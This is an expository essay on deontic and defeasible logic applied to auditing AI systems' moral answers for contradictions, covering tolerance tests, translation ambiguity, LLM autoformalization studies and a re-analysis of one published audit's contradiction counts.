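Agglomeration is hard to give up completely. Suppose you ought to repay Ben in cash or by bank transfer, and you ought not to use cash. You obviously ought to pay by transfer, but this follows only if you can combine the two duties.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who argued in the early 1970s that deontic logic should allow dilemmas, considered a compromise called *consistent aggregation*, which joins two duties only if it is logically possible to fulfil both (van der Torre and Tan 2003). It joins your duties to Ben but does not join $O A$ with $O \neg A$. However, van Fraassen found that this restriction alone doesn't work. Let $H$ be "the doctor sets fire to the hospital".

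1. $O A$, and $O \neg A$, because saving the second patient involves not saving the first.
2. $O(A \vee H)$, because saving the first patient necessarily makes "$A$ or $H$" true.
3. $O((A \vee H) \wedge \neg A)$, by joining line 2 with $O \neg A$. The rule allows this, since the formula in brackets is consistent.
4. $O H$, because that formula implies $H$.

It follows that the doctor has a duty to set fire to the hospital. Almost anything could replace $H$, so this is a moral version of the explosion that a contradiction causes in classical logic. Line 2 causes the problem by weakening a duty before joining it with another. We can avoid this by joining only the original duties and then drawing consequences from the result.

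John Horty, who uses defaults to represent reasons, showed that default logic can represent conflicting duties without contradiction. If a doctor has a duty to save each of two patients, each duty becomes a default with no prerequisite. One default concludes $A$, that she saves the first patient, and the other concludes $B$, that she saves the second. Given that she can't save both, there are two extensions, both consistent. She saves the first patient in one and the second patient in the other. Horty distinguishes two accounts of what she then ought to do.

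On the *conflict account*, she ought to do anything that at least one extension contains. She ought to save the first patient and she ought to save the second, but she has no duty to save both, because no extension contains $A \wedge B$. Agglomeration therefore does not hold in general on this account.

On the *disjunctive account*, she ought to do only what every extension contains. Each extension contains "$A$ or $B$", so she ought to save one or the other, but neither $O A$ nor $O B$ holds as an overall duty. This account keeps both agglomeration and "ought implies can". It is a version of the view that there are no genuine dilemmas.

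The choice between the disjunctive and conflict accounts affects what counts as a contradiction. Suppose the system adds that the doctor may leave the first patient as long as she saves the second. This is correct on the disjunctive account, but on the conflict account, with "permitted" meaning "not forbidden", it contradicts $O A$. The auditor therefore has to find out whether "she ought to save him" was an overall verdict or a statement of one patient's claim on her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defeasible reasoning can represent such a clash without treating the rules as logically inconsistent or the clash as merely apparent.

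### Marcus and Donagan on consistent rules

Marcus argued that a moral code can produce dilemmas and still be consistent. She proposed, by analogy with the consistency of sentences, that a set of rules is consistent if there is a possible world in which people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises.

She illustrated this with a card game. Two players each turn up a card. Black cards beat red cards, and high cards beat low ones. A red ace against a black two leaves the players stuck, because each rule gives the trick to a different player. The rules are still consistent on her definition, because the cards could fall so that this never happens.

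By the same standard, "Never lie" and "Protect people from serious harm" are consistent, since there could be a world where nobody ever needs to lie to protect someone. Greenspan adds that, for Marcus, a code that allows dilemmas can still guide action if it includes a second-order principle that people should avoid situations of conflict. A hospital could follow that principle by having a second doctor on call.

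Alan Donagan replied in 1984 that this standard is too weak for a moral system that claims to rest on reason. In such a system, each precept is a claim about what reason requires of anyone, in any situation to which it applies. If a person who has done nothing wrong can't obey two precepts that both apply, at least one of them is false, because reason can't require the impossible. This is so even if the person could have obeyed both in other circumstances. The remedy is to revise the precepts until such conflicts can't occur.

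Donagan allowed one exception, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, for people whose own earlier wrongdoing has left them no innocent option. McConnell makes the same allowance for someone who knowingly makes two conflicting promises. That person will break one of them whatever he does, but he could have avoided the situation by not making both promises.

Donagan's demand makes sense for philosophers who already accept what Koons and Seung (1997), in *Defeasible Reasoning and Moral Dilemmas*, call classical deductivism, which they find in most ethical theory since Aristotle. On this view, ethical truth is consistent and completely determinate, and every particular ethical truth follows from general principles without exceptions. Answering questions about doctors and lies doesn't commit an AI system to either claim. If an auditor uses Donagan's standard, "inconsistent" means that the system's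 code fails to give everyone a way of doing right. That is a reasonable complaint, but it is different from saying that the code contradicts itself. Payette (2017) similarly says that, intuitively, a code can be normatively inconsistent without being logically inconsistent.

Taken literally, Marcus's definition wrongly counts "Keep every promise" and "Break every promise" as consistent, because nobody disobeys either rule in a world where nobody makes promises. A better definition would require a world in which each rule has something to apply to.

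### Duties that arise from a breach

A naive checker fails on another pattern, which involves no dilemma. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a puzzle about duties people acquire by breaking other duties. To illustrate it with the car dealer who lied about a set of brakes, let $l$ be "the dealer lies" and $m$ be "the dealer admits to having lied".

1. $O \neg l$: he ought not to lie.
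2. $O(\neg l \rightarrow \neg m)$: it ought to be that if he doesn't lie, he doesn't admit to having lied.
3. $l \rightarrow O m$: if he does lie, he ought to admit it.
4. $l$: he lies.

Lines 1 and 2 give $O \neg m$ (he ought not to admit it), and lines 3 and 4 give $O m$ (he ought to admit it). Standard deontic logic doesn't allow both, so the checker reports a contradiction, even though the four English sentences are an ordinary description of a dishonest dealer.

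The auditor could remove the contradiction by writing line 3 in the same form as line 2, as $O(l \rightarrow m)$, but line 3 would then add nothing to the duty not to lie. Van Fraassen (1972) points out, using the example of a thief's duty to make restitution, that $O \neg l$ already implies $O(l \rightarrow m)$ whatever $m$ is. The dealer's duty not to lie would equally imply that it ought to be that if he lies, he lies again. And if the dealer did lie, the auditor could not derive that he ought to admit it.

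Writing line 2 in the form of line 3, as $\neg l \rightarrow O \neg m$, is no better. In classical logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so this formula follows from the fact that he lied. Every combination makes the set contradictory or one of the sentences redundant.

Deontic logicians have responded with a special notation for conditional duties, such as $O(m \mid l)$ for "given that he lies, he ought to admit it". One common interpretation ranks possible situations. The dealer tells the truth in the best situations overall, and he admits his lie in the best of the situations where he lies. These claims don't conflict because they are about different groups of situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another solution, which treats the step from a general imperative to a person's actual duty as defeasible. The dealer's duty to keep quiet about a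 lie then no longer applies once we learn that he lied.

A breach is easy to confuse with an exception. Ana's lie to the attacker was an exception to the ban on lying, and under A3 she did nothing wrong. The dealer's lie broke a ban that still applied to him, so he has something to admit. Suppose a system has the rule "Don't lie, and if you do lie, own up quickly". An auditor who treats the second clause as an exception will wrongly record that the system permits some lies.

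### When can defaults contradict each other?

If "Lying is wrong" and "Lying is not wrong" are written as two of Reiter's defaults, they produce two consistent extensions, although as generalizations they plainly conflict. In *Deciding Consistency of Databases Containing Defeasible and Strict Information*, a conference paper written in 1989, Goldszmidt and Pearl (2013) complained that the existing logics for defeasible reasoning had no formal treatment of such inconsistencies. They proposed one, building on work the philosopher Ernest Adams published in 1966 and 1975.

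Their definition uses probability. A defeasible rule $\varphi \Rightarrow \psi$ requires the probability of $\psi$ given $\varphi$ to be very high, and a strict rule $\varphi \rightarrow \psi$ requires it to be exactly 1. (Goldszmidt and Pearl use the two arrows the other way round.) A set of rules is consistent if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, some assignment of probabilities satisfies

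$$P(\psi \mid \varphi) \geq 1 - \varepsilon \ \text{ for each defeasible rule}, \qquad P(\psi \mid \varphi) = 1 \ \text{ for each strict rule},$$

and gives the "if" part of every rule a probability above zero. This last condition supplies what Marcus's definition lacked, because nobody can satisfy a pair of opposed rules by imagining a world where they never apply.

The definition requires only that a suitable assignment of probabilities exist. Those probabilities needn't match how often anything happens, so A1 ("Lying is wrong") doesn't go back to being a count of wrong lies. For sets that contain only defeasible rules, Goldszmidt and Pearl report that their notion of what follows from a set is equivalent to one that ranks situations by how normal they are. An auditor who prefers not to use probabilities can therefore think in terms of normality instead.

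Goldszmidt and Pearl prove that a simple procedure, the tolerance test, gives the same answer as trying out every assignment of probabilities, which would be impossible. A set of rules *tolerates* a rule if, in some possible case, the rule applies and holds and no rule in the set fails. A rule fails when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. The test has two stages.

1. Look for a defeasible rule that all the remaining rules tolerate, both strict and defeasible. Set it aside and look for another. If some defeasible rules remain and none of them passes, the set is inconsistent.
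2. Once no defeasible rules remain, check that the strict rules together tolerate each strict rule. If they don't, the set is inconsistent. Otherwise it is consistent.

The auditor never has to go back and try a different order. Setting a rule aside leaves fewer rules that could fail, so a rule that passed before will still pass.

### The test on three sets of rules

For these runs, let $l$ mean "the act is a lie", $s$ "the act saves a life" and $w$ "the act is wrong".

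*Lies are normally wrong, and lies that save a life are normally not wrong.* The rules are $l \Rightarrow w$ and $l \wedge s \Rightarrow \neg w$. To test the general rule, we need a wrong lie that doesn't violate the other rule. The dealer's lie is one, because it was wrong and saved nobody. We then set the general rule aside, which leaves only the rule about saving a life. That rule holds in the case of Ana's lie. There are no strict rules to test, so the set is **consistent**.

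We can confirm this with numbers. Suppose a lie has a 99% chance of being like the dealer's and a 1% chance of being like Ana's. Then a lie has a 99% chance of being wrong, but a lie that saves a life has a 0% chance of being wrong. We can bring the 99% as close to 100% as we like by shrinking the 1%.

The order of testing also affects how we read the result. If we had tested the rule about saving a life first, it would have failed, because any case in which it holds is a lie that isn't wrong, which breaks the general rule. It passes only after we remove the general rule, which is typical of a rule that describes an exception.

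*Lies are normally wrong, and lies are normally not wrong.* The rules are $l \Rightarrow w$ and $l \Rightarrow \neg w$. Any lie that satisfies one rule violates the other, so neither rule passes and the set is **inconsistent**. The probability that a lie is wrong and the probability that it isn't add up to 1, so they can't both be close to 1.

*Every lie is wrong, and lies that save a life are normally not wrong.* The rules are $l \rightarrow w$, which is strict, and $l \wedge s \Rightarrow \neg w$, which is the only defeasible rule. The defeasible rule holds only for a lie that saves a life and isn't wrong, and any such lie breaks the strict rule, so the set is **inconsistent**. Goldszmidt and Pearl's example, in which all birds fly, penguins are typically birds, and penguins typically don't fly, is inconsistent for the same reason. Changing "all birds fly" to "birds typically fly" makes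 their set consistent, and changing "every lie is wrong" to "lies are normally wrong" does the same for the set about lies.

Reiter's logic wouldn't detect the problem in this last set. Because "every lie is wrong" is one of the known formulas, the default about saving a life never applies, and the checker returns one consistent extension in which Ana's lie was wrong. An auditor who relied on extensions alone would miss the speaker's real contradiction.

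The tolerance test is also stricter than classical logic about rules without exceptions. "Every lie is wrong" and "No lie that saves a life is wrong" are classically consistent, because both are true if no lie ever saves a life. The test rejects them at its second stage, because the second rule can't apply to any lie without breaking the first. This is usually the right result for principles, since people who assert a principle about lies that save a life think such lies are possible.

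Sometimes, though, a set fails the test only because the test assumes that every rule has possible cases. Suppose a speaker holds that no lie can save a life, and also that lies which save a life are normally not wrong. The set fails even though the speaker hasn't contradicted himself about what is wrong. An auditor can detect this by reversing the rule's conclusion, so that lies which save a life are normally wrong, and running the test again. If the set was consistent before the rule was added, and it fails with either version of the rule, the rest of the set leaves no possible case for the rule to cover.

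The test needs little computation when an audit involves only a few principles. With 20 defeasible rules and 10 strict ones, it checks for a suitable case at most 220 times ($20 + 19 + \dots + 1 = 210$ in the first stage and 10 in the second). Each check can be slow if the formulas are complicated, but fast methods exist for simple rules, where each rule infers one fact from a list of others. When the test fails, the fault is among the rules that remain, so the auditor knows where to look.

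### Conflict, exception and contradiction

Suppose the speaker says that lies are normally wrong ($l \Rightarrow w$) and that acts that save a life are normally not wrong ($s \Rightarrow \neg w$). These rules pass the test, because the dealer's lie fits the first and a truthful rescue fits the second. The speaker hasn't said whether an act that is both a lie and a rescue is normally wrong or normally not wrong, and the set would be consistent if we added either answer. Two rules *conflict* when they apply to the same case and support opposite conclusions, and nothing the speaker has said decides between them. The doctor's two duties conflict in the same sense.

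If the speaker adds that lies which save a life are normally not wrong, the conflict becomes an *exception*. Both general rules still hold, and we now know what the speaker thinks about cases where both apply. A3 adds such an exception for the attacker's case.

A speaker's statements form a *contradiction* when there is no possible situation in which they are all true and every rule has something to apply to. A single word such as "every" can be enough to produce one, since the exception above contradicts "Every lie is wrong".

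A conflict between duties can also become a contradiction, but only when combined with further principles, such as agglomeration together with "ought implies can". If the auditor supplies these principles and the system never accepted them, the finding is spurious. But if the system has said that the doctor ought to save each patient, that she can't save both, that nobody ought to do the impossible, and that anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, then the contradiction is real, because the system itself has asserted every premise of the seven-line derivation.

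## Why is it hard to translate moral answers into logic?

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that an English sentence doesn't always correspond to a single formal concept. Even a three-word moral answer can have several defensible translations, and perhaps only one of them leads to a contradiction.

### Four translations of "Lying is wrong"

To translate A1 ("Lying is wrong") into logic, an auditor has to make two independent choices, which give four possible translations. The rule can be a strict universal or a default, and "wrong" can mean an overall verdict, $W$, or Ross's weaker $C$, "something counts against the act".

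The table shows the result of testing each of them against A3 ("It is not wrong to lie to an attacker about where his victim is hiding"). A3 and the facts of Ana's case together imply $\neg W(c)$, where $c$ is her lie.

| | "Wrong" as an overall verdict | "Wrong" as something that counts against the act |
|---|---|---|
| **Universal** | $\forall x\,(L(x) \rightarrow W(x))$ gives $W(c)$. **Contradiction** | $\forall x\,(L(x) \rightarrow C(x))$ gives $C(c)$, which is compatible with $\neg W(c)$. Consistent |
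| **Default** | $\frac{L(x)\,:\,W(x)}{W(x)}$ doesn't apply to $c$, because A3 blocks it. Consistent | $\frac{L(x)\,:\,C(x)}{C(x)}$ gives $C(c)$, which is compatible with $\neg W(c)$. Consistent |

Only the translation that makes a universal claim about overall verdicts contradicts A3, and changing either decision removes the contradiction. Speakers don't choose their meanings at random, and for Kant the contradictory translation is the right one, so it doesn't follow that a reported contradiction has a one-in-four chance of being real.

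A3 also contains the word "wrong", and a speaker could use A3 to mean that nothing counts against lying to the attacker, $\neg C(c)$. Allowing both readings of A3 gives eight combinations, three of which are contradictory. Both universals contradict the stronger reading, $\neg C(c)$, provided that whatever is wrong overall has something against it. Neither default contradicts it, because it blocks them both.

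Linguists have a rough test that helps in choosing between a universal and a default. They insert an adverb such as "usually" or "normally", and if the meaning hardly changes, the sentence is probably a generic. Thakral, in *Moral principles as generics*, applies the test to "Stealing is wrong" and finds that "Stealing is usually wrong" means nearly the same. He calls the test suggestive rather than conclusive and expects committed Kantians to disagree about how the sentence sounds. The test doesn't help with the meaning of "wrong", because he thinks principles of both kinds pass it.

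### Other choices in a single answer

The word "justifiable" can express either permission or obligation. Suppose a system answers, "Lying to the attacker is justifiable." If $q$ stands for "you lie to the attacker", the auditor could write $P\,q$ (you are permitted to lie) or $O\,q$ (you are required to). The weaker reading is usually more natural, but a speaker who thinks the victim's life depends on the lie may well mean the stronger one. If the system adds that you may also refuse to answer, the auditor writes $P\,\neg q$, which contradicts $O\,q$ but not $P\,q$.

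**"If" with "ought."** "If you promised to keep the secret, you ought to keep it" can be translated as $p \rightarrow O\,k$ or $O(p \rightarrow k)$, the same choice as with the car dealer's duty to admit his lie. Suppose you did promise, and the system also answers that you ought to tell the police ($O\,\neg k$). The first formula then implies $O\,k$, which contradicts $O\,\neg k$ in standard deontic logic. The second implies only $O\,\neg p$, that you ought not to have promised, which is a sensible belief.

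Computer policies can be ambiguous in a similar way. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) discusses a policy that might hold at all times or only for requests that actually arrive. Its method keeps two formulas, a stronger one that implies the original statement and a weaker one that follows from the statement, and records the gap between them as unresolved.

Hedges such as "may" and "could be considered" are ambiguous. "A doctor may hide a diagnosis" can grant permission, $P\,d$, or predict what some doctors will do, $\Diamond d$. "Hiding it could be considered wrong" might politely assert that it is wrong, or it might only report that a reasonable person could think so. If a system says that hiding the diagnosis could be considered wrong and could also be considered acceptable, a translator who drops the hedges writes a contradiction. Putting $\Diamond$ in front of each claim avoids the contradiction,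 but "it is possible that this is wrong" doesn't quite mean "a reasonable person could think this is wrong".

The same word can mean different things in two answers. A system might say that lying is always wrong, and later that it was fine to tell a friend you had no plans for her birthday while you were organising a surprise party. If "lying" means saying anything you believe to be false, the two answers conflict. If it means betraying someone's trust with a falsehood, they may not. To translate the answers into logic, the auditor has to decide whether to use the same predicate for both. An auditor who uses one predicate for two different meanings can introduce a contradiction that wasn't in the answers, or can miss a real one by using two predicates for the same meaning.

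**Unstated exceptions.** "Doctors must keep their patients' secrets" surely doesn't forbid a doctor from sending a patient's records to a specialist at the patient's own request. An auditor can translate the sentence as it stands or add "unless the patient consents". Adding the clause is probably more faithful, but then the auditor has to decide whether to add exceptions for court orders and epidemics too.

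**Background premises.** An auditor who supplies missing premises may introduce the conflict. The doctor's duties to her two patients, $O\,A$ and $O\,B$, lead to a contradiction only with further principles such as "ought implies can". *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) extracts moral dilemmas from texts without adding such principles. Its prompt instructs a language model that the two duties "SHOULD be mutually exclusive when possible" and suggests writing them as a statement and its negation. The doctor's duties would then become $A$ and $\neg A$, which have no "ought" in them and contradict each other without further premises. That makes sense for a project looking for dilemmas, but an audit that used the same instruction would report contradictions that its translator had introduced.

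These choices multiply. An answer with five independent two-way choices has 32 possible translations.

### How far do trained coders agree?

Law is a good source of evidence because lawyers and programmers have been translating statutes into logic since the 1980s. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three legally trained research assistants to translate parts of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic, which adds obligations and permissions to Nute's defeasible logic. The three had already worked together on a larger coding project.

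In the first week the coders worked alone on four exceptions to copyright, such as copying for research or parody. At the start of the second week they spent two hours agreeing on a list of basic terms, then worked alone on three different sections. Each coder had up to seven and a half hours a week. A program then compared each pair of coders by matching the text of their terms and rules. The researchers repeated the comparison after tidying up differences in spelling, tense and structure by hand.

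| Average overlap between two coders | Week 1 (no agreed terms) | Week 2 (agreed terms) |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4% | 58% |
| Terms, after tidying | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after tidying | 17% | 39% |

The figures exaggerate the disagreement about meaning. One coder may write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another may write it as two, and the program counts no match. Coders also split the text more or less finely, and in the first week one used 106 terms where another used 47. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing nine language models' translations of EU provisions by the decisions they lead to rather than by their wording. The improvement in the second week is hard to interpret because the sections were different from those in the first.

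Some of the disagreements were nevertheless about meaning. The Act lists matters "to which regard shall be had" in deciding whether copying for research is fair. Two coders wrote these as obligations and the third did not, although Australian courts treat "shall" here as imposing a duty.

Coders also differed more subtly over a right to rent out works "other than a computer program". One made "not a computer program" a condition of the rule. Another wrote a general rule and a separate exception for programs that overrides it. Witt and colleagues consider both versions technically sound, but the two can give different results. If nobody has established whether a work is a program, the first version doesn't grant the right because its condition is unproved, while the second grants it under the general rule.

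An auditor can expect at least as much trouble translating moral answers into logic, because the coders had a fixed text, shared training, definitions in the Act and a body of court decisions, none of which comes with a chatbot's reply about lying.

### Language models as translators

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) tested language models on the same kind of task in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*. They gave eight models step-by-step instructions and a few examples, and asked them to translate into logic 22 passages from an Australian telecommunications code's rules on handling complaints. They compared the results with a translation by experts.

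In one set-up, GPT-4o wrote 36 rules, of which 29 (81%) matched an expert rule in both conditions and conclusion. It missed the other 23 of the experts' 52 rules. No set-up found more than 36 of the 52 (69%). The models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly, but had more trouble with the conditions. A version of GPT-4o with extra training on other parts of the legal code wrote 45 rules. The conclusions of 42 matched an expert rule, but only 35 also had the right conditions. This is worrying for an audit of moral answers, because exceptions belong in the conditions. The perfect labelling is also less reassuring for such an audit, because a legal code uses words like "must" where a moral answer may use "justifiable".

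The expert translation was an uncertain standard. An earlier team had counted 36 rules in it, while Horner and colleagues counted 52. The translation also omitted some duties that the code supports, so models lost marks for including them.

An auditor of moral answers will rarely have an expert translation to compare with. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a check that doesn't need one:

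1. A model translates the English sentence into a formula.
2. It translates the formula back into English, without seeing the original.
3. It translates the new English sentence into a second formula.
4. A logical checker tests whether the two formulas are equivalent.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translated 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic. Each body of law had a fixed vocabulary, so the models didn't have to invent terms as the copyright coders did. On the first attempt, between 45% and 67% of the translations were equivalent, depending on the model and the type of law.

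These figures don't measure the share of faithful translations. A rule can fail even if the first translation was faithful, because the model may make a mistake when translating the formula back. One of the researchers judged 25 of the first formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that failed. The other four each had one detail wrong.

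Rules with exceptions were among those that kept failing even after the system tried to repair them. If a rule suspended a duty under some condition, the model sometimes turned the exception into a positive statement when translating the rule back into English, and then translated that statement into a formula with the opposite meaning.

Passing the check doesn't guarantee that the translation is correct either, as A1 shows. Suppose a model translates "Lying is wrong" as $\forall x\,(L(x) \rightarrow W(x))$, translates this back as "Every lie is wrong", and then translates that sentence into the same formula. A1 passes because the two formulas are identical, although the first translation changed its meaning. Repeated translation can miss the same error. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that translates each requirement five times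 and flags it as ambiguous if the results are not all equivalent. A model that habitually reads generics as universals would translate A1 the same way each time, so the system would not flag it.

Models may also add premises of their own. *Know Your Limits* (Amrollahi and colleagues, 2026) found that models' formalizations of legal texts contain axioms absent from the source.

*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) used one model to draft a scenario and a rule from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and four others to score each draft for realism, form, logic and law. Four hundred drafts scored above the threshold. Six human annotators chose 120 of the clearest and sorted them into good and bad, and a legal expert reviewed the result. The study gives no error rate, and each annotator judged different drafts, so their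 agreement is unknown.

In one case, a company hires an outside health provider to examine its machine operators. The law lets the provider process their medical data for occupational medicine. The model's rule was coherent and ran without errors, but it wrongly applied this exception to the whole programme, so it also allowed the company's personnel department to use the workers' anxiety scores.

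The models also weighed interests against each other where the law grants an absolute right. This error makes a strict rule defeasible, which is the reverse of the usual mistake with A1. An auditor therefore can't correct for a translator's errors by assuming that its formulas are always too strict.

### Why a valid formula can misstate the claim

A syntax check only tests whether a formula obeys the grammar of the logic and ignores what the symbols stand for. It accepts $\forall x\,(L(x) \rightarrow W(x))$, and it would also accept $\forall x\,(L(x) \rightarrow \neg W(x))$, which means that no lie is wrong.

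*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a translation passes a computer's check but gets the meaning wrong. Eight systems translated 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. For one system, 87.2% of the translations passed Lean's check, but only 57.7% also satisfied two language models that judged whether the meaning was preserved. Human reviewers confirmed that real translation errors made up 23.8 points of this 29.5-point gap. For other systems, the gap was as small as 1.3 points. Moral answers are probably harder to translate faithfully, because their terms are less exactly defined than mathematical ones.

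A translation into logic can be wrong because it omits a single condition. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. This is true only if the set is not empty, because a function on an empty set has no values and so no maximum. Mathematicians often leave this condition unstated. A translation that omits it is grammatical but false, and according to the paper, current translation systems would accept it.

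No program can close this gap completely, because only the speaker knows the intended meaning. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) makes this point about software and defines two ways in which a formula can be right. Adapted to moral answers, the definitions are:

- A formula is *sound* if every situation in which it is true is one in which the speaker's claim, as intended, is true.
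- A formula is *complete* if it is true in every situation in which the speaker's claim, as intended, is true.

If the speaker allows exceptions, the universal translation of A1 is sound but not complete. "Lying is wrong" is true in a world where every lie is wrong, but it can also be true in a world where Ana's lie was fine, and the formula excludes that world.

Completeness matters more than soundness for an auditor who reports contradictions. Suppose every formula in an audit is complete, and the checker proves that no situation makes them all true. Any situation that made all the speaker's claims true would also make all the formulas true, so no such situation exists and the contradiction is real. This argument fails if some formula is sound but incomplete, because that formula may exclude the situation the speaker had in mind. A formula that is complete but unsound is too weak, so it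 can hide a contradiction but can't create one. Added premises are likewise safe only if they are true in every situation the speaker's claims allow.

### The case for forcing a choice

Some people who translate law into code regard the difficulty as a benefit. A programmer can't leave a rule vague, so the work exposes questions that readers had passed over. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) surveys examples, several of them from France. Researchers who translated housing benefit rules into Catala, a programming language for law, found small interpretive choices that somebody had to make. According to both the survey and *Closing the Loop* (2026), work on family benefits in Catala also exposed an error in existing software. The survey attributes the error to OpenFisca, a separate program that had left out a rule, whereas *Closing the Loop* attributes it to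 the French benefits agency's official software.

The argument applies to moral answers too. If a system can't indicate which of the four translations of A1 it means, its principle gives little guidance about Ana's lie. Trying to translate the principle reveals that the answer was vague, which is different from being contradictory. An auditor who picks one translation and reports what follows from it has made the claim exact without finding out whether the system would accept that version.

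A precise rule can also be wrong. Witt and colleagues give the example of Australia's "robodebt" system, which automatically matched data to find people who had been overpaid welfare. Legal errors in its code led the government to demand repayment of hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe, and resulted in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

Forcing a choice between translations is most useful when someone with authority over the text can then make it. Australian coders often have to wait for a court to interpret a statute, because the country's courts do so only to settle a real dispute. An auditor can immediately ask the AI system which translation matches its answer, but a system that confuses "lying is wrong" with "every lie is wrong" may choose the wrong one.

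## Have published audits of language models reported spurious contradictions?

At least one published audit has reported spurious contradictions. Nokhiz and colleagues reported that language models contradicted themselves in up to 78% of comparisons. That figure comes from seven pairs of answers, and no pair gives opposite verdicts on the act it discusses. Some of the other conflicts they reported look real, and they missed at least two reversals. Readers can check this against the prompts, model answers and formulas in the audit's appendices. The recount and the judgements on particular pairs below are a re-analysis of that material, not Nokhiz and colleagues' own conclusions.

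### How the audit worked

The audit used four scenarios:

- **Dementia.** Your dying mother has forgotten that her husband died five years ago and wakes up terrified each morning, asking where he is. You tell her he is at the grocery store.
- **Library.** You manage a library system and must either expand the busy branches or spread the money evenly across small ones.
- **Hospital.** You direct a hospital and fund a palliative care wing for 10 terminally ill children instead of a screening clinic that would save 50 adults a year.
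- **Dismissal.** Company policy requires you to dismiss an employee for repeated violations, but the employee is remorseful and going through a hard time.

For each scenario, Nokhiz and colleagues wrote nine prompts, three each to suggest deontology (the view that rules and duties make acts right), utilitarianism (the view that consequences make acts right) and virtue ethics (which focuses on the character of the person acting). No prompt named the theory it was meant to suggest, and each ended with "Is this morally correct?" Three small open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answered all 36 prompts, giving 108 answers. The human and Gemini-based translators then wrote the answers in a modal logic that adds $\Box$ ("necessarily") to $O$, $P$ and $\Diamond$ ("possibly").

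They compared two answers only if the model, the scenario and the school were the same. Each set of three answers makes three pairs, so there were also 108 pairs.

There are good reasons for this design. Deontologists and utilitarians disagree with each other, so a model that uses Kant's reasoning in one answer and Mill's in another may only be describing two theories. Nokhiz and colleagues argue that with the school and the scenario fixed, any remaining disagreement should come from the model. Formulas let them count how often clashes occur. They also argue that nobody can align a model with a set of values if the model can't follow its own principles.

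But their test for a conflict was looser than deriving a sentence and its negation. They looked for "conflicting conditions, contradictory characteristics, or mutually exclusive premises", which left much to the judgement of whoever compared the formulas.

### Nineteen conflicts in 108 pairs

The paper's tables give a fraction for each model, and multiplying that fraction by three gives the number of pairs. Each cell below covers nine pairs, three from each model.

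| Scenario | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | All schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 of 27 |
| Library | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 27 |
| Hospital | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 of 27 |
| Dismissal | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 of 27 |
| **All scenarios** | **9 of 36** | **7 of 36** | **3 of 36** | **19 of 108** |

The 78% comes from the top left cell, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. The overall rate was 18%, or 12% without that cell. Llama accounted for ten of the conflicts, GPT-OSS for five and Mistral for four.

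Nokhiz and colleagues give overall rates of 0.22 for utilitarianism and 0.1375 for virtue ethics, but their rows average 0.19 and 0.08. These small errors matter much less than whether the nineteen conflicts are contradictions.

### What "this" refers to

The word "this" in "Is this morally correct?" often refers to different acts within a set of three prompts that Nokhiz and colleagues describe as differing only in surface phrasing. In the deontological prompts about dementia, it refers to lying to your mother in the first prompt and telling her the truth in the other two. In the hospital set, it refers to funding the children's wing in the first prompt and funding the clinic in the other two. A model whose answers favor the lie should therefore answer yes to the first dementia prompt and no to the others.

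When the second dementia prompt switched to asking about telling the truth, GPT-OSS judged telling the truth, but Mistral discussed the decision to lie. An auditor who uses one symbol for "the moral correctness of this decision" in every answer may be combining claims about opposite acts.

The utilitarian prompts also change the facts. One library prompt states that funding small rural branches brings benefits that outweigh any loss to city users. Another states that spreading the money evenly will overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total use. Utilitarians judge actions by their consequences, so a consistent utilitarian could approve in the first case and disapprove in the second. Nokhiz and colleagues suggest that the models may have been adjusting to the different benefits that the prompts implied, which is what utilitarianism would require.

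One hospital prompt conflicts with its own scenario, in which a children's wing would relieve the pain of ten terminally ill children. According to the prompt, the clinic saves 40 more lives than the wing, as if the wing saved ten. GPT-OSS repeated the figure of 40, and Llama wrote that the wing would save the children's lives.

### The three worked examples

Nokhiz and colleagues explain their method with three examples, all from Llama.

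In one answer about library funding, Llama called it "morally justifiable" to fund small rural branches, and later a "morally correct decision". In another, it wrote that funding the busy branches could be considered morally justifiable from a utilitarian perspective. The translators wrote the first answer's verdict as $O\,r$ (it is obligatory to fund the small branches). They then argued that funding the busy branches must be forbidden, but the second answer allows it.

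The answers contradict each other only if "morally correct" means "obligatory". If the first answer means only that funding the small branches is permitted, then the answers describe two permissible options. There is some support for reading "morally correct" as "obligatory", because a strict utilitarian thinks that only the best option is right. But the reasons in Llama's answer were equality and social justice, not the greatest total benefit.

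Even on the stronger reading, the formulas as written don't contradict each other. With $b$ for "the library favours the busy branches", the second answer became $\Diamond\Diamond b$, which means that $b$ is possibly possible. An obligation to do one thing doesn't make the alternative impossible, since people sometimes fail to meet their obligations. The argument for a contradiction works only if $\Diamond$ means "permitted", and the notation already has a separate symbol, $P$, for that. The second answer also tends toward the same position as the first, because it ends by recommending an approach that serves every branch.

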